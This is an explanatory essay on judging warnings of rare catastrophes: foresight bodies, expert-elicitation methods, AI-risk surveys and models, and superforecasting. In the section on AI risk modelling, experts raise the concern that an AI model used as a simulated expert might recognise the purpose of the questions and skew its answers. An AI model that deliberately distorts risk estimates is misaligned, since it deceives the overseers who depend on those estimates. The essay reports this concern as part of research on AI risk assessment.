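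People with the same profile have often been wrong. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist with data and a strong sense of duty, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people. Meredith Whitney, one of Clarke and Eddy's own cases, was a bank analyst who saw in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties within a year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the actual defaults fell far short of that.

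Nobody has counted the mistaken warnings, so the value of the list is unknown. It depends on how many mistaken warnings also fit the signs. Suppose a government receives 1,000 serious warnings, of which 10 are right. If the signs fit 8 of the 10 correct warnings and only 10% of the 990 mistaken ones, then 107 warnings fit, and about one in thirteen of those is right. If the signs fit 40% of the mistaken ones, that falls to about one in fifty. A one-in-thirteen chance justifies a few weeks of an analyst's time, but rarely an expensive programme.

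An adviser can learn almost nothing from a warner's anxiety or abrasive manner, because both are common among cranks as well as experts. Whether any critic has answered the warner's data is probably a more useful sign. Markopolos, the financial analyst who exposed Madoff, had shown the American securities regulator that Madoff's reported returns were mathematically implausible, and the regulator's staff could have checked whether the trades existed.

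### A warning from inside the government

Sometimes the warning comes from the government itself. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating a global outbreak of a new strain of bird flu. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council took part. According to HuffPost's account of a *New York Times* investigation, the imaginary outbreak began in China, was spread by tourists and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill.

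Participants ran into problems that would soon be familiar. In the HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), officials wrote that:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no means of giving tasks to other departments. Both HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent briefings to the White House, and nobody was sure whose were official.
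- The department would need more than $10bn in new money as soon as a new strain appeared, and did not have it. Any delay would let other countries buy the available supplies first.
- The United States could not make enough vaccines, protective equipment, syringes or N95 masks, and in a pandemic it would not be able to import enough either.
- States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion, and both state and federal bodies had difficulty with remote work.

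HHS had a draft by October 2019, marked "for official use only". Robert Kadlec, the senior official in charge, signed the covering letter on 9 December and asked colleagues to turn the lessons into written policies and plans. The final version is dated January 2020, after China had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December.

The *Times* found that the administration had by then done little about many of the lessons. The White House pointed to an executive order on flu vaccines that President Trump had signed in September 2019. But Congress did not pass its first emergency funding for the coronavirus, $8.3bn, until 5 March 2020, nearly eight weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Just over a week later Trump declared a national emergency, and FEMA soon took over coordination of the response from HHS. The exercise was too pessimistic about FEMA's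 disaster fund, which HHS had thought would probably be unavailable in a pandemic. The president did open it.

Officials had known about several of these gaps for years, so they can fairly be criticized for not closing them, though not for failing to build mask factories between August and January. HHS designed the exercise around lessons from the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika. The national stockpile had given out most of its N95 masks in 2009, and successive governments never fully replaced them. Money for preparedness came after scares. According to a *Times* story that Pulse Uganda reprinted as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, part of the $5.4bn that Congress approved during the Ebola outbreak helped fund the office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

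The exercise showed what would fail in a pandemic but not how likely a pandemic was, so a budget official could not weigh the risk against other demands. Past flu pandemics provided a usable base rate. They had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about four in a century, which suggests a chance of roughly 4% a year.

### How foresight bodies lose their place

Governments have tried to correct for these incentives by setting up bodies to look ahead. These bodies are easy to cut because the savings are immediate and years may pass before anyone misses their work.

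The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch (Kunkle, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, 1995). Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. By 1995 it had 190 staff and a budget of about $22m, and it issued about 50 publications a year (AIP, *On the Edge*, 1995). It closed in September 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress on a promise to cut government.

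The official reasons for closing Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were cost and duplication. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) noted the argument that other bodies could do the same studies. Kunkle found that some members had raised that worry before the office opened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* attributes the closure mainly to symbolism, since a Congress that had cut its own staff could more easily cut other people's. Some members also suspected the office of bias. Both parties were divided, with the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens defending OTA and the Democrat Harry Reid opposing it. Several votes to save it were close.

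OTA tried hard to be neutral. Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that it had good reason to avoid taking sides because it served many committees and both parties. Its neutrality earned it respect, but few members of Congress had enough to lose from its closure to fight for it. Congress has since rebuilt some of OTA's capacity inside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

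The end of the Strategic Futures Group was more hostile. The group was a small team at the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the American spy agencies. The team wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that had come out every four or five years since 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's two leaders. One of them, Maria Langan-Riekhof, had previously led the group (Defense One, 2025). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said they lost their jobs over a report the administration found inconvenient.

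That August Gabbard abolished the group and scrapped its unpublished 2025 report. A *Fact Sheet* from her office, ODNI, said the draft broke professional analytic standards to promote a political agenda at odds with all of the president's national security priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials told the *New York Times* that the real obstacle was the report's attention to climate change. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar argued that hardly any other intelligence product was as far removed from current policy debates, because the reports identified possible problems without proposing solutions.

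The critics have a stake too, since several of them once worked with the council or for the previous administration. But the case Gabbard's office has made so far is weak. Breaking analytic standards would be a serious fault, but the office gave no example, and outsiders cannot check a draft they have not seen. An accurate forecast may contradict a president's priorities, so doing that is not a fault.

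The council could not easily defend itself by citing its past accuracy. Pillar credits earlier editions with anticipating pandemics and rising migration, but the reports described possibilities and seldom gave probabilities that anyone could score. James Wirtz and Roger George reviewed the 2008 edition in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) and complained that scholars and practitioners had spent little time studying what makes such studies right or wrong.

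Reviving the series would be slow because each report took months to prepare before a new administration arrived. Gabbard resigned in May 2026, but Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes further departures from the council's senior staff that summer.

From 1973, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared American and foreign military strength and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its closure. Staff were to move to other jobs, and Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) adds that the order also cancelled the office's contracts. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, reported that the Pentagon promised to rebuild the office to fit the department's priorities. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*,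 feared that the closure would shift attention to short-term problems and help China. Grassley, who had defended OTA thirty years earlier, had long accused the Office of Net Assessment of wasting money on outside research.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. The encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment* says that the Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget. But the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026), dated 24 June, still lists Net Assessment among "Former and Disestablished Positions". The office may have reopened without its old standing. Either way, when its staff were sent elsewhere, the office probably lost knowledge that a new budget cannot quickly replace.

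### Bodies and policies that lasted

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from across the parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also had members of both parties on its board, but its staff did the work. Finnish MPs do much of the work themselves, so they would lose a role if the committee were abolished. The committee has survived many changes of government, but it rarely handles legislation, and its survival does not prove that it has changed important decisions.

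Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, and the practice spread to the rest of the government. In 2009 the civil service set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, which is now in the Prime Minister's Office, close to the people who make decisions. The centre also trains officials from other ministries, so its methods do not depend on one small team. But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has not been tested by a change of governing party. Being close to power did not protect the Office of Net Assessment from a new defence secretary.

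In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compares pension reforms in Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States, some of which required people to pay more immediately for benefits decades later. Jacobs argues that governments make such investments when voters are unlikely to punish them at the next election, when they are confident that the long-term benefits will arrive, and when institutions stop organised groups from shifting the costs onto others.

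Canada met these conditions in the late 1990s. Actuaries had shown roughly when its public pension plan would run out of money, and the federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise contributions from about 6% of covered earnings in 1997 to 9.9% by 2003. Governments of different parties shared the blame for the increase, and an independent board invested the surplus. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population, so no single government could easily take money from the fund or reverse the deal.

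Confidence in the benefits is the hardest condition to meet for new technology. Actuaries can estimate how many people will turn 65 in twenty years, but nobody has comparable figures for AI accidents. Uncertainty also affects voters. In a survey experiment published in 2012, Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people favoured policies with earlier benefits mainly because they doubted that later ones would arrive, with little sign of plain impatience. Independent management and rules that are hard to reverse may therefore make prevention more popular as well as more durable.

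Governments can also make prevention easier to see. In the late 1990s FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1m and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the project in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area. Participants there credited the project with limiting the damage.

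## Asking specialists: wording the question and combining their answers

Officials who want a probability for an AI accident or an engineered virus have no actuarial tables, so they usually have to ask specialists. In expert elicitation, the formal way to do this, organisers write a question, get a probability or a range of values from each specialist, and combine the answers. The organisers' choices can change the result as much as the specialists' knowledge does.

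### Two definitions, 69 years apart

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The results appeared in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor have nearly the same definition. The first exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment. But the instructions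 for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored them.

The questions asked beforehand may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date. The gap surprised Grace and colleagues, who did not claim to know its cause.

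Even with a single definition, the form of the question can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years. Respondents who gave the chance of arrival by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, generally implied a later arrival than those who gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

The same survey's answers about extinction are inconsistent. One group of researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The mention of lost control probably brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely.

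Forecasts are harder to interpret when they use words instead of numbers, because people read the same word differently. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people put numbers on the word "possible", and the middle half of their answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of three to one against.

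Defining a forecasting question precisely can take months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran XPT, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalls that the team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier forecasts of "AI risk" had covered everything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone. Participants in XPT instead received about three pages defining a catastrophe caused by AI.

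### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

Even when a risk is precisely defined, people's estimates of a very small probability can depend on how the question is asked. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Both results are in the tournament's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

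The lower answer for extinction is 750,000 times smaller than the higher one. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which change mattered more. The examples of tiny probabilities may have lowered answers, but an empty percentage box may also have raised them, because people who think in whole numbers have nothing to write between 0% and 1%.

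Another possible reason is that people generally take "5%" to be a smaller risk than "1 in 20", as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports. Someone who thinks of extinction as a slight risk may therefore be content to write 5%, though this could explain only a little of the difference. The same paper suggests using expected frequencies for chances below 1%, and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. For example, 20 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000 are easier to compare than 1 in 500 and 1 in 3,333.

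One of the institute's employees, in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a personal guess. Even a much smaller effect would matter. If changing the format cut the experts' figures only a hundredfold, a 3% risk would become 3 in 10,000.

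Asking for frequencies can fail with specialists too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with Dutch doctors who treated oesophageal cancer. The researchers asked them to imagine a hundred patients with given characteristics, which the doctors found nearly impossible because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. When the doctors marked several probabilities on one line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks to look neat. AI researchers will find it no easier to picture a hundred AI catastrophes. It seems sensible to ask for a small probability as both a frequency and a number from 0 to 1, and to go back to anyone whose two answers conflict.

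### A vote share reported as a probability

Readers can also misunderstand which question panellists answered, as happened with LEAP, a repeated survey of specialists, superforecasters and the public that the same institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

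But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match, which is not the same as giving a probability. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it comes about, and 20% to choose it if it does not. Her answer should then be

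0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is the best answer because the organisers score by squared error. If they scored by the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%. If another expert with the same view of the panel answers 23%, he must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. If he expected shares of 70% and 5% instead, the same answer would imply a 28% chance, so the published figure is compatible with very different beliefs.

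Readers noticed the problem within days of publication in November 2025. The institute then changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked this unusual question because people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can count the panellists' votes and score the forecasts against them.

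The correction describes the question accurately, but it is still unclear what the answers mean. The wording and the scenarios ran to three and a half pages. At least one panellist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. People also interpreted the scenarios differently. One critic thought the "slow" scenario, in which robots load dishwashers in some homes, was far too ambitious, while some panellists thought it had already come about. The institute could have asked each expert for their own probability and, separately, for the share of the panel that would agree. That would have given it both an opinion to report and a forecast to score. The mistake affected one question out of 18, but that question came closest to what most readers wanted to know.

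### Delphi

In an ordinary meeting, people tend to defer to whoever speaks first or is most senior. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, at RAND, designed a procedure called Delphi to avoid this. In their first test, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after several rounds of questionnaires. The work was secret, and RAND did not publish it until 1963.

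Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the standard steps, each of which guards against a particular failure:

1. Every expert receives the same briefing, so that differences between them come from judgement and not from access to information.
2. Each expert gives an estimate alone, with written reasons. Nobody can copy the first speaker, and the reasons let others test the estimate.
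3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments behind the most extreme answers. Rank carries no weight, and a lone dissenter still gets a hearing.
4. The experts revise in private, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. People can change their minds without losing face.

Private estimates can lose their independence if everyone reads the same careless briefing. The background material on AI for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier forecasts of catastrophe, four of them exactly 5%.

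Delphi is slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed five power plants in a study published in 1990, it used several hundred experts over several years.

People who see the group's median may drift towards it just to fit in, so a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. The evidence is still fairly favourable. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. However, many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking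 specialists to forecast a disaster.

### IDEA

Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed a variant of Delphi called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), largely for environmental problems such as invasive species. It keeps Delphi's private answers but drops the push for agreement. Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out the steps in a 2018 guide.

In the *investigate* step, each expert studies the question alone and then gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two ends. The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range. The percentage matters because one person's "plausible" range may be another's wild extreme. The organisers use it to put all the ranges on the same footing. If an expert's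 best guess is *B*, the lowest value is *L* and the stated confidence is *C*, the lower end of a 90% range is

B − (B − L) × 90/C

An expert with a best guess of 100, a low of 80 and 50% confidence therefore gets a lower end of 64.

In the *discuss* step, the experts see everyone's answers without names and talk about the reasons. They may learn that two of them have read the question differently, or that one has evidence the others lack. The facilitator draws out arguments on both sides and does not ask for a consensus. The experts then *estimate* again in private, so that nobody has to defend a position in front of colleagues. The organisers *aggregate* the answers with a formula, usually a simple average, so that the most stubborn expert has no extra influence.

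### Weighting experts by their test results

A simple average counts the best and worst forecasters equally. Weighting them by reputation may not help; Burgman and colleagues found in 2011 that experts' standing among their peers was a poor guide to how well they answered questions with known answers. In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out a method for weighting experts by how well they do on a test, which he called the classical model.

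The experts begin with seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, so the ideal counts for 20 seed questions are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

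The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from the ideal. If *sᵢ* is the share of true values that landed in bin *i* and *pᵢ* is the ideal share, the departure is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

With *N* seed questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, and the best possible score is 1.

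Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. The score for each question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that lies in bin i. Suppose a quantity could range from 0 to 100 and three experts all give a median of 50. Expert A gives low and high values of 20 and 80 and scores 0.23. Expert B gives 40 and 60 and scores 1.15, and Expert C gives 45 and 55 and scores 1.76.

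An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all. If the three experts' ranges are similar on every question, the results might be:

| Expert | True values in each bin (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 65% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 35% |
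| C | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Suppose that A gives some disaster a 20% chance, B gives it 5% and C gives it 1%. The weighted forecast is about 15%, while a simple average is about 9%. C gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but the correct answer fell outside those ranges on 12 of the 20 seed questions.

Experts like C are common. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies carried out since 2006 and found that 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In a test published in 2017, they used some of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the combined forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

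Robert Clemen's 2008 test was less favourable to performance weights. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in only nine. Cooke objected that this check is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight when the answers to that question are combined. The objection is sound, but Colson and Cooke's test is not independent, since Cooke invented the method.

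The weights are also fragile when there are few seed questions. If two of B's outlying true values, one at each end, had landed one bin further in, B's calibration score would have been 0.62 and B's share of the weight would have risen from 35% to 76%. Fergus Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that organisers should usually prefer equal weights, partly because seed questions may not resemble the real one. That problem is acute for AI, because organisers can test a specialist on recorded cyberattacks but have no past AI catastrophes to ask about.

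### Elicitation in models of AI risk

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combine several of these tools for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They start from a specific scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack companies with malicious software, and break it into quantities that experts can estimate. After working out the risk without AI, they choose indicators, such as a model's score on a cybersecurity test, and use the IDEA procedure to ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to estimate the spread of possible damage.

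Suppose 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $10m of damage. The expected damage is $100m a year. If AI raises the attempts to 6 per group and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $240m a year. Neither increase looks dramatic, but they multiply, and a test of the AI model alone would not show how.

Estimates for the separate steps of an attack are hard to combine when the steps depend on each other. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works 3% of the time if the steps are independent. If all five depend on the same underlying skill, it could work up to 50% of the time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the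 dependencies properly is laborious because ten quantities have 45 pairs to consider.

Specialists who understand both AI and, say, cybercrime are scarce, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi with panels of five simulated experts, each a model instructed to adopt a particular professional background. To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

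That is a good result on a fairly easy problem. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels' estimates correlated negatively with the true scores on two of the three benchmarks. The estimates had evidently depended on prior information about which AI systems are strong. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, though nobody knows whether the human panels were right.

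Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on such risk models with 22 experts, who had doubts about every kind of forecaster. Superforecasters might do well on some estimates, but it was unclear whether they could judge how much an AI model helps with one technical step of an attack. The experts worried that using simulated experts would be circular, because the estimates of the danger would come from the same kind of system that may pose it. A more capable AI model might even recognise what the questions are for and skew its answers.

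The participants also doubted the models that use the estimates, because small changes to uncertain inputs can change the result greatly. Any model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, so its total is probably too low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that such a model is better suited to comparing precautions than to showing that a system is safe enough to release. Two models may give different figures for the annual damage and still rank the same precaution first. Malcolm Murray helped write both this paper and SaferAI's method, so some of the doubts come from someone with a reason to play them down.

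### Signs of a poor elicitation

Apart from its trouble with one question, LEAP is a useful standard for judging other panels. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute sends out new questions every month and plans to continue until 2028, so it can track how views change and score each group as outcomes become known. For most quantities, panellists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds.

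The background information given to experts can affect their forecasts. When the panel forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist by 2030, the organisers told it that the existing share was 2%. A revised version of the study behind that figure put the share at about 4%. The panel's median forecast was 18%, and it might have been higher if the organisers had used the revised figure.

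An adviser reading any panel's results should first find out who declined to take part. Grace and colleagues heard from only about 15% of the researchers they contacted, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes catastrophic AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median is therefore not the view of the whole profession, though that doesn't make them wrong, since some may have joined the movement because they had studied the danger.

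Undefined terms are easier to detect. If nobody can name an event that would prove the forecast wrong, the panellists were probably not all answering the same question. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about students' use of AI from their analysis because so many people had misread it.

Missing reasons are a bad sign because, without them, confusion over an ambiguous question can look like a real disagreement about the risk. On one step of a ransomware attack, Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panels and the human experts gave systematically different answers. The written explanations showed that the instructions were unclear about what to take as given. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got consistent estimates.

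A single pooled number hides how uncertain the experts are and how much they disagree. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Across the questions where panellists gave ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Publishing only the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

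Suppose every member of one panel gives a disaster a 10% chance, while another panel splits evenly between 19.9% and 0.1%. Both average 10%, so a regulator who sees only the average would treat them alike. But with the divided panel, it would be worth taking a few weeks to find out what the two halves disagree about before acting on the number.

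## Forecasters chosen for their track record, and prediction markets

Besides eliciting forecasts from subject experts, an adviser can consult people whose past forecasts were accurate, whatever their training, or let people bet on an outcome and estimate its probability from the market price. These two methods have done well on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year, but a catastrophe that may never happen is a much harder test for them.

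### Tetlock's political experts

From 1987 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). He usually gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (*Expert Political Judgment*, online chapter), and they rated how likely each one was from 0 to 10. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have given each outcome a one-in-three chance.

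Tetlock published the results in 2005. The average expert had done only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Experts also did little better in their own field than outside it. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than the foxes, who drew on many small ideas and doubted their own ability to predict. Experts who disliked leaving a question open were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

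Tetlock and colleagues point out that the study, which people often cite as proof that experts know nothing, gave the experts little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. It also included no generalists with a proven record, so it could not show that such people would have done better.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the contest that could show this. From 2011 to 2015, five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

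The project also used the contest to run experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes them. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The project randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see what the crowd thought, work in teams, or trade in a prediction market. Some also received about 45 minutes of training. At the end of the year, the project named the 60 most accurate people, five from each group, superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve.

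The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. These scores are half the published figures because the published figures use the doubled version of the score.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
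| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. As a group, they did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year scores had been luck. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. But the project had also given them talented colleagues and a flattering name, and Tetlock and colleagues say they do not know how well the same people would have done without these.

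Tetlock and colleagues estimate that recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better statistics for combining the forecasts added another 35%. The main technique was to push the average forecast away from 50%. If several people each hold a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than 70%. A simple version squares the odds, which turns 70% (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9).

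Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. The best forecasters knew more about politics, were more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their answers more often. The project also asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used in explaining a forecast. According to Kokotajlo, the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy was looking for similar past cases, that is, starting from a base rate.

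The questions behind all this evidence stayed open for an average of 102 days in the first two years. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA chose questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The superforecasters' record therefore shows very little about how well they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, or forecast events decades ahead.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the contest's top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. The claim made superforecasting famous. The closest published evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the contest for IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the two groups on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014.

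The study compared the analysts' prediction market with the project's best algorithm, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result away from 50%. The two sides therefore differed in their method of combining forecasts as well as in who made them. As technicalities and Yagudin (2022) point out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the study also found that the analysts' market did about as well as a market of the project's volunteers. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Only people with security clearance could trade in the analysts' market, so it was probably small, and nobody knows how many of its traders were forecasting outside their speciality.

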